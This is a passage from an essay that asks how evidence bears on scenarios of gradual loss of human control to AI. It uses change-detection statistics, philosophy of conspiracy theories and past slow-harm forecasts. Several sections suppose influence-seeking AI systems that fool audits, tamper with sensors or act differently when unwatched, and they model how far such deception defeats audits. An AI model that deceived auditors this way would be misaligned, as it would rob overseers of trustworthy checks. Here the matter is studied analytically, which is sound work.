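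The drop also raises the heavy-automation version's share of the rival's weight to nearly four fifths, so a second drop of the same size has a ratio of only about 2.5. The combined ratio for the two drops is still about 20, but most of that came from ruling out a version of the rival that few people would go on defending. Labour's share doesn't help much with the harder remaining question of whether people stay in control of a heavily automated society.

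The range of rivals also affects false alarms. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, observes that most work on change detection fixes the rate of false alarms for one particular version of normal. Mei considered the reverse problem, which fixes how quickly an observer must detect one particular harmful change and then makes false alarms as rare as possible. This may suit gradual failure better, because people have a clearer idea of which changes they must not miss than of how much ordinary disruption the next few decades will bring.

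The scenario is also a family of hypotheses, since Christiano didn't say how much worse matters would get, but it can still be tested. In *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection*, Liang and Veeravalli (2021) assume only that the average reading after a change exceeds some chosen level above the old average. Their version for small shifts requires knowing only the average and variability of normal readings, though someone still has to choose the level. If a defender of the scenario won't name a minimum effect, the shift could be arbitrarily small, and detecting it could take arbitrarily long.

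### When the gauges are wrong

The models also assume that the readings are undistorted. Christiano's automated economy optimises for the appearance of prosperity, and if it succeeded, the indicators would understate the change. If observers expect a shift of d under the scenario but less than half of it shows up in the readings, the readings lie closer to what the benign rival predicts, so evidence builds up for the rival even though the scenario is true. With an expected shift of 0.5s and a visible one of 0.2s, 24 years of readings would give a likelihood ratio of about 0.55 instead of 20.

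The opposite mistake is just as easy. If an ageing population moves the indicator by more than half the predicted amount, and observers have left ageing out of their model of the rival explanation, evidence builds up for a false scenario. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows both kinds of error in simulated data. When the assumed models are wrong, the running total can rise before anything has changed, so observers must set a very high threshold to avoid constant false alarms. The total can also fall after a real change, which makes detection very slow.

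More readings from a distorted measure only make observers more confident of the wrong answer. An independent measure can correct the error if it isn't distorted too, as when a household survey finds burglaries missing from police figures. Christiano expected overt tampering to arrive late, so by his account most measures should be usable for much of the early stage. Calculations that assume accurate readings are fairly reliable for that period but much less reliable afterward. Defenders of a scenario can also respond to missing evidence by proposing a version that is harder to detect, but that changes the hypothesis, and the change makes the scenario less probable.

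How informative an observation is depends on which hypotheses are being compared and how it is measured. The quiet period favoured gradual over sudden failure by almost two to one but did not help distinguish gradual failure from the benign rival. Better instruments can change the result even when the hypotheses stay the same. If the owner of the house replaces the crude ruler, whose readings vary by 20 mm, with an instrument whose readings vary by 2 mm, the expected likelihood ratio passes 20 in year 4 instead of year 19. It is therefore reasonable for a scenario to predict ordinary trouble, just as it is reasonable to predict that a failing foundation will crack the plaster. An owner who has only the crude ruler is also reasoning soundly, as long as their belief stays about where it began after ten years of imprecise readings.

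## How an uninformative prediction becomes a self-sealing one

When evidence can't distinguish a gradual AI failure from normal conditions, predicting such a failure is harmless as long as people give that evidence little weight. The harm begins when they let ambiguous evidence raise their confidence in the prediction, or find reasons why contrary evidence shouldn't lower it. This can happen in four ways. They may count trouble as confirmation and treat the absence of trouble as a sign that the failure is hidden. When expected signs fail to appear, they may switch to a version of the scenario that never predicted those signs, without becoming any less confident. They may set no deadline for the prediction, and they may dismiss doubters in advance because the scenario predicts doubt. Each of these habits resembles a reasonable one, so people can fall into it without noticing.

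### Counting trouble and calm on the same side

On 21 February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, California attorney general Earl Warren told a congressional committee in San Francisco that a lack of sabotage was a bad sign. Officials feared that Japanese Americans were forming a fifth column, a hidden group that helps an enemy from inside a country. According to the Los Angeles Times (2021), neither the FBI nor the military had found any evidence of sabotage. Warren acknowledged that many people took this to mean that nobody had planned any, but he called it "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" (Digital History, *California Attorney General Earl Warren*). He said it convinced him, perhaps more than any other factor, that the enemy was timing its attacks as it had timed Pearl Harbor. The US government later interned Japanese Americans.

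Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, quoted Warren from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes and examined his words as a claim about probability. A fifth column might hold back, but a state without one would be even more likely to see no sabotage. Suppose a careful fifth column had a 0.90 chance of doing nothing for eleven weeks, and the chance of a quiet eleven weeks without one was 0.99. The likelihood ratio of the quiet is then 0.91, which counts slightly against a fifth column. Even if the saboteurs were certain to wait, the ratio would rise only to 1.01. So the quiet could be weak evidence against a fifth column or almost no evidence, but hardly the best evidence for one.

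Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay thought this was too simple. One suggested that officials were already confident that a Japanese spy network existed because they had secret information from decoded messages and informants. Another distinguished three possibilities: almost no saboteurs, scattered and uncoordinated saboteurs, and a disciplined organisation that chooses when to strike. The absence of sabotage counts heavily against scattered saboteurs, so it makes a disciplined organisation more likely by comparison. Someone could therefore become more worried about a coordinated attack while becoming less sure that there were any saboteurs.

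Warren's wording partly fits this kinder reading. He spoke of "the sabotage we are to get", as if the only open question were when it would come. But he was answering people who doubted that anyone had planned sabotage, and the quiet was evidence for their view. His words also don't show how he would have interpreted an actual attack. One commenter was sure that people would have used it as further evidence against Japanese Americans. That seems likely, but it is a guess, and we would need to know how Warren would have interpreted an attack, as well as the quiet, to say that he counted every outcome as evidence for the same conclusion.

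In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), the philosopher Karl Popper recalled that a Marxist could find support for Marx's theory of history on every page of a newspaper. The Marxist found it in the news, in the way the paper presented the news, which revealed its class bias, and especially in what the paper left out. Such a reader would take both a report of a strike and the absence of such a report as confirming the theory.

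A believer in gradual AI failure could read the news in the same way. They would take a lobbying scandal as evidence that institutions were slipping out of human control, and a year without one as evidence that the automated economy made the failure hard to see. With the probabilities used earlier, a scandal raises the odds of the scenario by about 6% and a scandal-free year halves them. Someone who raised the odds by 6% every year, whatever happened, would learn nothing from the news, yet their belief would rise from 10% to 39% in thirty years.

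### Retreating to a hidden version

Jehovah's Witnesses predicted that the Second Coming of Christ would take place in 1873–74. When it did not, they argued that Christ had returned, but as an invisible spirit. In *Here be Dragons*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry (2011) calls this a deflationary revision, because the believer keeps the prediction by weakening it. He also cites a scene from Evelyn Waugh's novel *Brideshead Revisited* in which a priest asks a prospective convert what it would mean if the Pope said it was going to rain and no rain fell. The man supposes that it would be raining "spiritually" and that people were too sinful to see it.

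Moving to a hidden version of a scenario can still be correct reasoning. Suppose someone gives a gradual-failure scenario a probability of 10%. They assign 60% of that probability to a version in which visible signs appear by a certain date, such as automated companies disappearing with their investors' money, and 40% to one in which the process stays hidden for longer. The date then passes with no signs.

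| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of no signs | Belief after no signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario, visible version | 6% | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| Scenario, hidden version | 4% | 0.95 | 4.2% |
| Benign rival | 90% | 0.95 | 94.5% |

The probability of the scenario as a whole has fallen from 10% to 5.5%, and the hidden version now makes up 76% of what remains. So the person is right that if gradual failure is under way, it is probably the hidden kind. The probability of the hidden version has even risen, from 4% to 4.2%, just as the probability of gradual failure rose earlier when a quiet period counted against sudden failure.

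The mistake is staying at 10%. To be at 10% after seeing no signs, the person would have had to start at about 17%. The error grows each time they repeat it. If the scenario splits in the same proportions over a second set of signs, and then a third, and none of them appears, the probability should fall to 3.0% and then to 1.6%. Someone who has explained away all three absences and still gives the scenario 10% is assigning it about six times the probability they should.

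A believer could object that the hidden version was always the main one. If it had made up 90% of the scenario instead of 40%, the absence of signs would have lowered the scenario's probability only to 9.3%. But the appearance of signs would then have raised it only to 22%, instead of 53%. People are tempted to use the 40% figure when signs appear and the 90% figure when they don't. Writing down the split beforehand prevents this, just as writing down the probabilities does.

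It also matters whether the hidden version predicts anything new. Boudry draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who accepted that every scientific research programme protects its central claims with additional assumptions. The programme degenerates when those assumptions do nothing else. Suppose crime figures stay low and a believer proposes that automated police systems are suppressing complaints. Household surveys can test that version. If the surveys also find few burglaries and the believer then decides that the systems have corrupted the surveys too, the believer has explained away a result without proposing another test. One such move might be correct, since both sources could be corrupt, but the believer should become less confident after making it.

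### Predictions without a deadline

A loss of control would verify the prediction that humans will some day lose control to AI, but no amount of waiting could refute it, because the loss could always come later. Warren's testimony had the same problem. In the fuller quotation in the Los Angeles Times, he said that disaster had not struck California "because it has been timed for a different date". He gave no date, so if March had passed without a disaster, he could still have expected one in April or later.

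Years without a loss of control become evidence against the scenario once a forecaster spreads the probability over a definite period. Suppose a forecaster gives the scenario a 10% probability and assumes that, if it is true, the loss of control is equally likely in each of the next 20 years. Ten years without it lower the probability to 5.3%, and nineteen lower it to 0.6%. If the period is 500 years, ten years without it lower the probability only to 9.8%. A forecaster who names no period cannot do this calculation and can stay at 10% indefinitely. These figures assume that people would recognise the loss of control when it happened, which is doubtful in gradual scenarios.

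A forecaster can also keep moving the deadline. Someone who says every year that the loss of control will come within 20 years is making a new prediction each time. That may be reasonable if they have learned something that justifies a delay. Otherwise, each year without a loss of control should have made them less confident, and repeating the same figure hides this. Boudry describes a related mistake among readers of Nostradamus, who credit him with every verse they can match to an event and can say that the rest have yet to come true, so no verse ever counts against him.

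Many reasonable forecasts have no date. A surveyor may not know when a wall will become unsafe but still be able to predict that it will crack badly once the foundation has dropped 30 mm. That prediction can be tested whenever the foundation reaches that point. A gradual-failure scenario could likewise tie its divergence point to a condition, such as AI systems doing most paid work. If the condition never arises, the prediction remains untested, and its supporters can't count the intervening years as a success.

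### Dismissing the doubters in advance

If a scenario predicts that many people will see nothing wrong, their seeing nothing wrong is poor evidence against it, but that doesn't justify dismissing their reasons before hearing them. *Evidential Preemption*, by the philosopher Endre Begby (2021), examines cases where a speaker makes a claim and also warns listeners that they will meet evidence against it. The warning is meant to suggest that this evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already taken it into account, not that listeners should hold the claim more cautiously. Begby argues that this can inoculate an audience against later evidence and leave it open to manipulation. For example, an activist might tell a meeting that economists will insist that everything is fine, because the system is very good at making things look fine.

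Begby doesn't think every such warning is manipulative. People with limited time and knowledge often need help with complicated evidence, and a doctor who warns a patient about a misleading website may be doing them a favour. He argues that the warning can work even on a rational listener, because anyone with good reason to accept a speaker's claim normally also has good reason to trust the speaker's judgement of the evidence, including the judgement that the evidence on the other side is no good.

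In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) argues that the warning itself gives a listener no reason to discount what comes later. He imagines asking a stranger for the time and being told that it is 2 PM but that other people may say it is 4 PM. A listener would naturally trust the stranger less. Begby had already set aside trivial cases like this one, because the listener knows of no reason why others would be wrong about the time. Butzer therefore turns to the US Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. A passer-by who warned him about the opposing arguments would give him no reason to ignore them. A professor of constitutional law might, but only because he already had grounds to trust her expertise. Another professor of equal standing who disagreed would cancel her advantage.

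Butzer argues that on hearing the warning, the listener learns that others disagree and should immediately become less confident. When the disagreement later turns up, it changes little because the listener has already allowed for it. According to Butzer, Begby replies that a warning can still matter when the listener has good reason to trust the first speaker and knows nothing about the second. Butzer answers that even then, the listener has learned that an apparently sincere person disagrees and should give that at least some weight.

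Butzer's side of this exchange is the stronger one for AI forecasts. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting a society's loss of control to AI, so a forecaster can't cite past success when warning people about critics. Expertise in machine learning might justify trusting a forecaster on how the systems work, but much of the dispute is about economics and politics. Robin Hanson objects that smarter agents don't make principal-agent problems worse. Replying that the scenario predicts sceptical economists would not address his argument about how agents behave.

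In a stronger form of this habit, the believer takes doubt as support. Boudry gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who said people rejected psychoanalysis because it threatened to expose their repressed wishes. Some Marxists attributed outsiders' criticism to the critics' class. David Jacobs, a historian who wrote about alien abductions, claimed that the aliens had "lulled us into an attitude of disbelief", which is close to Warren's claim that Californians were "being lulled into a false sense of security". This reasoning fails because people usually doubt false theories at least as readily as true ones, so the likelihood ratio of doubt is rarely above 1.

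### Protection from outside and from within

Either a belief's defenders or its own structure can shield it from criticism or evidence, and the difference affects where the blame belongs. In a 2011 article, Boudry and Johan Braeckman used the term "immunizing strategy" for a protective argument that someone brings in from outside the belief system, and "epistemic defence mechanism" for a protection built into the system. They described five types of protection, each of which can take either form and has a possible counterpart in arguments about gradual AI failure.

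| Type | An example from Boudry | What a believer in gradual failure might do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous concepts and moving targets | Freud stretched "libido" from sexual desire to a general self-love to explain soldiers' war neuroses | Treat evidence that companies pursue proxies as evidence that people are permanently losing control |
| Explaining results after the event by a hidden cause | A water diviner left out his failures because his powers had not been working at the time | Decide which AI systems were influence-seeking only after seeing which did harm |
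| Conspiracy thinking | Evidence for the official story shows how good the cover-up is | Take a clean audit as proof that the systems fooled the auditors |
| Changing the rules of debate | Alternative therapists reject controlled trials because every patient is unique | Reject every statistical comparison because no earlier society had advanced AI |
| Invisible escape clauses | Parapsychologists blame failed experiments on "negative psi" from sceptics | Attribute every missing failure to a repair that nobody recorded |

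The right-hand column lists things people could do, some of which would occasionally be justified. For example, an AI system might fool an auditor. Such a defence becomes suspect when people use it whenever they need it and don't ask what else would be true if it were correct.

Boudry doubts that the line between strategies and mechanisms is strict, because a defence that people first bring in from outside can become part of the theory. For example, parapsychologists who began by excusing failed experiments came to describe psychic powers as elusive by nature. Boudry also allows that a defence mechanism can follow from a theory's central claims. If Freud had been right about the mind, people would have resisted his ideas for hidden reasons. So a defence mechanism doesn't show that a theory is false or that its author is dishonest, but it does mean that the theory's supporters need evidence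 of another kind.

The ordinary-looking early stage of a gradual-failure scenario is closer to a defence mechanism than to an immunizing strategy. It follows from the process the scenario describes, and it protects the scenario only partly, because the late stages and some early measurements would still be informative.

### What is in the scenarios and what readers might add

Christiano, Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues all describe early stages that are compatible with both trouble and calm. Christiano expects law enforcement to create a false sense of security, which is almost the phrase that Warren used. But Christiano is describing how a future system would hide its failures, while Warren was using the quiet around him as evidence that the danger was real. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues allow for less crime and better public services. They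 all treat a good year as compatible with the scenario, but none of them claims in these passages that it supports the scenario. The habit of counting both outcomes as confirmation would have to come from readers. Zvi came closest in the comments on Christiano's post, where he leaned towards thinking that the decline had begun, but he was interpreting trouble and did not mention treating calm as further proof.

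Readers could also slide between a modest claim and a bold one, as the first row of the table describes. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this to a medieval castle, whose defenders enjoy the open land around it but retreat to the stone tower under attack. Here the tower is the claim that companies and governments chase what is easy to measure, which hardly anyone disputes, and the open land is the claim that this ends in a permanent loss of control. Richard Ngo complained that Christiano's post was vague, and vague wording makes it easier to move between the two claims without noticing. When critics pressed Christiano, however, he made his scenario bolder and easier to refute by telling Shulman that he did expect a robot takeover.

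Christiano's original post already described well-behaved influence-seeking systems and an absence of medium-sized failures, so he did not add these hidden features later to explain a failed prediction. The post also allowed for a clear warning shot, but it did not say how probable a version with warning shots was relative to one without. Readers could choose those probabilities after the event to suit themselves. If a decade of widespread automation passed without a serious failure, a believer could say that Christiano had predicted this, and a critic could say with equal justification that he had predicted the opposite.

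Of the four problems, only the missing deadline is plainly in the scenarios themselves. Kasirzadeh gives no timescale. Christiano is more definite, estimating about a year between the loss of steering and a takeover, but observers would have no recognisable starting point from which to count that year. Kulveit and colleagues give no date either, but they expect labour's share of income to fall, which can be checked. If AI systems did most of the work and that share stayed near its present level, the result would count against their account. None of these authors claims that the passing years can't count against their predictions, but readers could still make that mistake because there is no deadline.

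Christiano expects well-informed people to disagree in good faith about how things are going, so he doesn't dismiss doubters in advance. But someone else could take his suggestion that legislation might weaken people's ability to perceive problems, and dismiss a sceptic by saying that this has already happened to them. That reply would undermine the believer too, because if people have become worse at judging the state of society, those who think it is going badly have no more reason to trust their impressions than those who think it is going well.

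## Whether a hidden process excuses missing evidence

A person who explains away missing evidence may be right, because some processes leave little evidence while they are under way. Philosophers have debated this excuse most fully in discussions of conspiracy theories. Gradual-failure scenarios share a logical form with those theories, since both predict that some of the evidence for them will be missing or misleading. The comparison is not meant to discredit the scenarios, none of which depends on a secret plot among people.

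### Keeley's defence

*Of Conspiracy Theories* (Keeley 1999) defines a conspiracy theory as one that explains an event by the secret actions of a fairly small group. Such a theory can be true. Watergate, in which President Nixon and his aides covered up their side's part in a burglary, fits the definition. The US government's own account of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which blames a handful of men, fits it too. Keeley asks whether people can reject the bad theories as a class, as David Hume tried to do with reports of miracles. Like Hume, he is asking what people have good reason to believe, which can differ from what actually happened.

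Critics often call conspiracy theories unfalsifiable because believers treat contrary evidence as part of the cover-up. Keeley replies that this excuse is less arbitrary than it looks, because conspirators have good reason to mislead investigators. They are not all-powerful, so they must work in secret or other people would stop them. He thinks falsifiability is a fair demand in natural science, where the thing under study is "neutral with respect to our queries" and doesn't try to deceive the investigator. Nixon, by contrast, obstructed the people investigating him, and they might never have exposed him if they had given up at the first contrary evidence.

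Keeley still rejects many conspiracy theories, for a different reason. He argues that as time passes and no proof appears, the believer has to distrust more and more people and institutions. Most knowledge depends on trust. Few of us, for example, have checked for ourselves that gold is an element. His extreme case is Holocaust denial, because someone who thinks conspirators could fake six million deaths has little reason to believe that the Second World War took place. Keeley doesn't say exactly how much distrust is too much.

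A believer in hidden AI failure could end up in the same position. If they decide that AI systems have corrupted the audits, then the official statistics, then the scientific journals, they have also rejected the machine learning research that first made the scenario plausible to them.

### Vague and specific cover-ups

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, agrees that anyone who believes in a conspiracy should expect some misleading evidence. She denies that this can justify resisting all of it. She uses "conspiracy theory" more narrowly than Keeley, for a belief in a conspiracy whose holder uses the conspiracy to dismiss any contrary evidence they could normally come across. If C is the existence of the conspiracy and E is any such evidence, then for this person

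P(C | E) = P(C)

On this definition, two people can believe the same story while only one holds a conspiracy theory. Napolitano imagines believing that acupuncture cures most diseases and that drug companies are hiding this. If acupuncture's failure to cure her flu would shake the belief, it is not a conspiracy theory.

She finds only two conditions under which a rational person's belief could stay fixed like this. One is certainty, which nobody can rationally have about a secret plot. The other is that every contrary observation is just as probable with the conspiracy as without it, and she argues that only a very vague theory could meet this condition. A conspiracy theory makes one claim about what the conspirators did and another about how they are hiding it. "Somebody planned the 9/11 attacks and is hiding the truth" is compatible with anything investigators might find. But a theory that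 government officials demolished the Twin Towers with a particular explosive implies that there should be enough of its residue at the site. If investigators don't find enough, the theory becomes less probable. A believer who then adds the investigators to the plot is changing the theory to save it.

Claims about AI differ in the same way. The claim that AI systems are gaining control and hiding it could explain away almost any observation. If the claim is instead that an automated police system lowers reported burglaries by discouraging complaints, investigators know which figures to distrust and can still use insurance claims as evidence.

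Napolitano also considers Keeley's later argument that people who learn of a prediction about themselves can change their behaviour to defeat it. She accepts that this happens but sees two limits. Conspirators can't change what they have already done, so a theory about a past event still makes predictions that they can't defeat. And if they could interfere with every prediction, the right response would be to suspend judgement. Her point about the past is less useful for gradual AI failure, which lies mostly in the future. A capable system might read a published list of the warning signs auditors look for and avoid showing them.

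Philosophers who prefer Keeley's neutral definition have objected to Napolitano's. Suppose someone believes for two years that a secret network runs the government, dismisses every objection, and then gives the belief up when its inconsistencies become too obvious. By Napolitano's definition, this person never held a conspiracy theory, because evidence eventually changed their mind, but most people would say they did. Complete immunity to evidence may also be rare, even among stubborn believers. These are good objections to her use of the term, but they don't affect her argument that a specific claim must be open to some contrary evidence. They also fit her view that the fault lies in how a person holds a belief.

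In *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, Dentith would judge each theory separately. Only some conspiracy theories claim that somebody has planted false evidence, and Dentith treats that claim as an additional hypothesis needing its own support. Refuting that claim removes one excuse but doesn't show that there was no conspiracy. People who know of past incidents can also reasonably find the next alleged cover-up more plausible. In 2016, for example, it emerged that the office of the CIA's inspector general had deleted its copy of a 6,700-page report on the agency's interrogation programme. The CIA called the deletion a clerical error. By the same reasoning, a claim that an AI system has fooled its auditors should be more credible if similar systems have done so before, and less credible if auditors have looked hard for such deception and rarely found it.

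### Why traces are hard to erase

Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, argues that bad conspiracy theories share a defect that justifies suspicion before anyone examines the details. He starts from an asymmetry described by the philosopher David Lewis. An event usually has many separate effects, and a few of them are often enough to work out what happened. Carol Cleland, another philosopher, used this to explain why the perfect crime is so difficult. A burglar who wipes away one footprint still has to remove the others, as well as the fingerprints.

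Larger plots leave more traces. Before the 9/11 attacks, the CIA and the FBI together held enough information to work out al-Qaeda's plan, though they failed to share it. By the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could tell the president who was responsible. Secretly preparing the towers for demolition would have taken weeks and involved dozens or hundreds of people. Thousands of motivated amateurs have looked for a document or confession proving this happened, and have found none.

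Boudry argues that missing evidence means little early in an investigation, when hardly anyone has searched, but much more after a long search. A believer can reply that the investigators were part of the cover-up, but that makes the plot bigger, and a bigger plot should have left more traces. If Lee Harvey Oswald shot President Kennedy on someone's orders, only a few people need have been involved. It takes a larger plot to explain why the official inquiry, chaired by the same Earl Warren who had testified about sabotage in 1942, found no sign of such orders. Boudry's rule of thumb is to reject a theory once it needs conspirators of almost superhuman intelligence and power. He calls such theories epistemic black holes, because their excuses for missing evidence follow so naturally from their central claim that no evidence can persuade a believer to give them up.

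Boudry admits that his argument faces a selection problem. Historians know only about exposed conspiracies, so their records can't show how many succeeded. His principle still gives a reason to expect large plots to fail, but not an estimate of how often they do.

The researcher David Grimes modelled how quickly large conspiracies leak, using three real cases, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme. Dentith objects that outsiders exposed all three, counting Edward Snowden as an outsider who discovered the surveillance. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often conspirators give themselves away. This weakens Grimes's estimate more than Boudry's argument, because Boudry would expect outsiders to find traces.

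Keeley doubts large conspiracies partly because he expects some member to feel guilty and tell a lover or a relative. People can't count on such confessions from AI systems. But a system that was secretly gaining influence would probably still have to move money, send messages or use computers, and outsiders could look for records of this activity.

### Slow processes and deceptive agents

Keeley contrasts neutral subjects with those that mislead investigators, and gradual failure could stay hidden in either case. A process can be hard to detect because it is slow and noisy, without having any power to fake evidence. The foundation of the old house, for example, doesn't interfere with the owner's measurements. Keeley's excuse for missing evidence doesn't apply here, and better instruments help a great deal. If the foundation is sound, five yearly readings with the crude ruler would typically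 favour soundness over sinking by only about 1.07 to 1, while five with the finer instrument would favour it by about 970 to 1. After five years, the owner can reasonably say "it's too early to tell" if they used the ruler, but not if they used the finer instrument.

Agents that conceal what they are doing can defeat a good instrument. Suppose auditors test an AI system for influence-seeking behaviour. Let c be the chance that a dangerous system can fool the audit, and m the chance that the audit misses a dangerous system that isn't fooling it. If harmless systems always pass, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

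c + (1 − c) × m

Without deception, c is zero and the ratio equals m, so a perfect audit would rule out the danger. If c is 0.5, the ratio is 0.7 for an audit that misses 40% of undisguised cases and 0.5 for a perfect audit. To lower it further, the auditors would have to make the system less able to deceive them.

They could also run several audits, but this helps less if one deception can defeat them all. The table starts from a 10% belief that the system is dangerous. It assumes c is 0.5 and each audit is perfect unless the system fools it.

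| Clean audits | Belief if one deception fools every audit | Belief if the system must fool each audit separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.01% |

The middle column shows the strongest form of Keeley's excuse, in which every audit after the first adds nothing. The last column is closer to Boudry's view, in which a criminal has to remove every trace separately. Real audits would fall somewhere between the two. Ten tests that rely on the same AI tool may share a weakness, whereas a test of the system, a check of its bank transfers and interviews with its users probably share fewer weaknesses.

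The middle column is a problem for Napolitano's account. In a footnote, she also counts a belief as self-insulated if contrary evidence can lower it to some threshold but no further. A person who followed Bayes' rule would hold such a belief here, because their probability would never fall below 5.3%. She could reply that a system able to fool every audit resembles an all-powerful conspirator, whose existence would predict nothing in particular. That is a reason to give such a system a low probability at the start, but it doesn't make the threshold irrational. The threshold is 5.3% only because the person began by giving half of their 10% to a system that could fool every audit, so they need to be able to defend that starting assumption.

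Boudry's suspicion applies here too, because the excuse requires very capable deceivers. Christiano's scenario included them from the beginning, but a believer could still commit the fault Boudry describes, which is to assume more capable deceivers in order to save the theory. They would do this if they raised c, the chance that a deceptive system fools an audit, after every clean audit. For example, they might say before the first audit that a system has a 50% chance of fooling it, and after the fifth that it was always certain to fool all five.

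Boudry's point about time may also work differently for AI. When investigators look into a past crime, the criminals have already done most of their hiding, while the investigators keep searching. In Christiano's scenario, the systems become more capable, so c rises. A clean audit of a weak system would then be better evidence than a clean audit of a much stronger one, unless auditing improves equally fast. If Christiano is right that AI systems would start tampering with sensors only late, c should be fairly low for much of the early stage, at least for audits that rely on sensor records. Clean results from that period would be evidence against the claim that influence-seeking systems already exist, but weaker evidence about whether later training will produce them.

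### Which kind of hiding the scenarios describe

Three of the five reasons for expecting the early stage to look ordinary (familiar causes, small steps and competent repairs) involve no deception and leave the records accurate. Someone who relies on these reasons can't use Keeley's excuse. If people measured carefully for long enough to detect the predicted change and found nothing, that should count against the scenario.

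Well-behaved influence-seeking systems are at the other extreme. They would act as Nixon did, and both Keeley's excuse and Boudry's suspicion fully apply to them.

The remaining reason, an economy that optimises for the appearance of prosperity, falls in between. Nothing in such an economy needs to intend deception, but the economy isn't neutral in Keeley's sense, because it responds to whatever people reward. Suppose a city learns from a household survey that its automated police have been suppressing complaints. If the city then rewards the police system for good survey results, the system may find ways to influence the answers, and the survey will become less reliable too. Better instruments help in this case, but mainly while people don't reward good results on them.

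### What the excuse costs

An excuse for missing evidence can stop a hypothesis from losing support, but it can't add any. If influence-seeking systems were certain to pass an audit and harmless ones nearly always passed, auditors would learn almost nothing from a pass. Likewise, officials would have learned almost nothing from Warren's quiet weeks if saboteurs were certain to wait. Keeley observes that believers in conspiracy theories often go further and treat evidence against the theory as evidence for it. Napolitano finds it hard to imagine a case where this is correct, since evidence that seems to count against a conspiracy should be at least as probable without one.

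But an observation that looks reassuring can sometimes be a bad sign. Suppose an honest benefits office would report an error-free year once in a hundred years, while an office whose AI system was suppressing complaints would report one once in five. An error-free year would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of suppression. This doesn't contradict Napolitano, because a perfect record was never evidence of honesty. Evidence could also weaken the suspicion, since an ordinary number of errors would have a ratio of about 0.8 and count slightly against suppression.

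Such judgements depend on background knowledge. Dentith argues that people can't tell whether evidence is too lucky to be genuine without some idea of how common fabrication is. A convenient discovery by the police deserves more suspicion if it dates from a time when officers often planted evidence. To judge the benefits office's record, someone would need to know how often honest offices have perfect years. Without knowing that, the believer is only assuming that the record is too good.

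The excuse can also become circular. Cardiff University's *The epistemic predicament of the conspiracy theorist* (2020) uses the example of the claim that the Covid-19 pandemic was biological warfare. Scientists published a statement in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, saying that the virus came from wildlife. A believer can treat the statement as fake, and so as support for the claim, only if they already have reason to think there is a conspiracy. Their reasoning is circular if their only reason to believe in the conspiracy is the biological warfare claim and their only evidence for that claim is the supposedly fake statement. A separate reason to believe in the conspiracy could avoid this problem.

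The same circular argument is easy to make about AI. A system passes its audit, and the believer says that it fooled the auditors. Asked why it would do that, they answer that it seeks influence. Asked how they know that, they point to its good behavior in the audit. A record of the same system behaving differently when it had no sign that anyone was watching would give the believer a separate reason for suspicion.

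Too many hypotheses can also use the same excuse. In a 2013 Gallup poll that Boudry cites, 61% of Americans thought that Oswald had not acted alone in killing Kennedy. When asked who else was behind it, 13% named the Mafia and 13% the federal government, with smaller shares naming the CIA, Cuba and several others. Boudry explains the disagreement by noting that any of these groups might have covered its tracks and planted evidence against another. He concludes that the available evidence can't decide between such theories. This goes too far, because evidence can be compatible with two theories and still support one of them more, and one may have been more plausible to begin with. But the excuse itself doesn't favor any of the theories, since all of them can use it.

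The same is true of an unexplained calm in a heavily automated society. AI systems might be hiding their influence, companies might be hiding their systems' failures, or there might be nothing to hide. Even if hidden AI influence would fully explain the missing evidence, it is only about as probable as it was before the calm. Anyone who has become much more confident in it needs grounds that don't depend on the calm, such as evidence that training tends to produce influence-seeking systems.

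## Climate change, resource limits and vCJD as earlier forecasts of slow harm

Forecasters of other slow harms have also had to explain why little harm was visible yet. In the 1970s, climate scientists expected warming that temperature records did not clearly show. In 1972, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology forecast that economic growth would end in decline, although output was still rising. In the 1990s, British epidemiologists warned that tens of thousands of people might die of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which had so far killed about a dozen. Enough time has passed to check these forecasts against the evidence, and some turned out to be much easier to test than others.

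### A warming that the oceans would delay

In July 1979, nine scientists met at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, at the request of the White House science office. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979), usually called the Charney report after the group's chairman, assessed how well anyone could predict the effect on the climate if carbon dioxide (CO2) in the atmosphere rose on a known schedule. It estimated that doubling the CO2 would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. If fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year, the doubling would come by about 2030.

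The group also expected the early stage to look normal. They thought the water below the ocean's surface layer could absorb more heat than earlier studies had estimated, and that this could delay the warming by several decades. They wrote that "we may not be given a warning" until there was enough CO2 in the air to make an appreciable change in climate inevitable.

The delay was a claim about heat and water that other people could check, although a sceptic could have complained that the theory now predicted both warming and no warming. For example, radioactive traces from nuclear weapons tests had already reached the deeper layer, which showed that it exchanged water with the surface.

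Temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by about 0.5°C between 1940 and 1970, while CO2 was rising quickly, which was still awkward for the forecast of warming. Madden and Ramanathan (1980), in *Detecting Climate Change due to Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, studied temperatures at 60° north and concluded that the predicted warming should already have been detectable there, but wasn't. They suggested that the oceans might be delaying it, or that something else was cooling the planet. This excused the missing evidence, but only for a limited time, because they also said that even with such delays the warming should be detectable by 2000 if it was coming at all.

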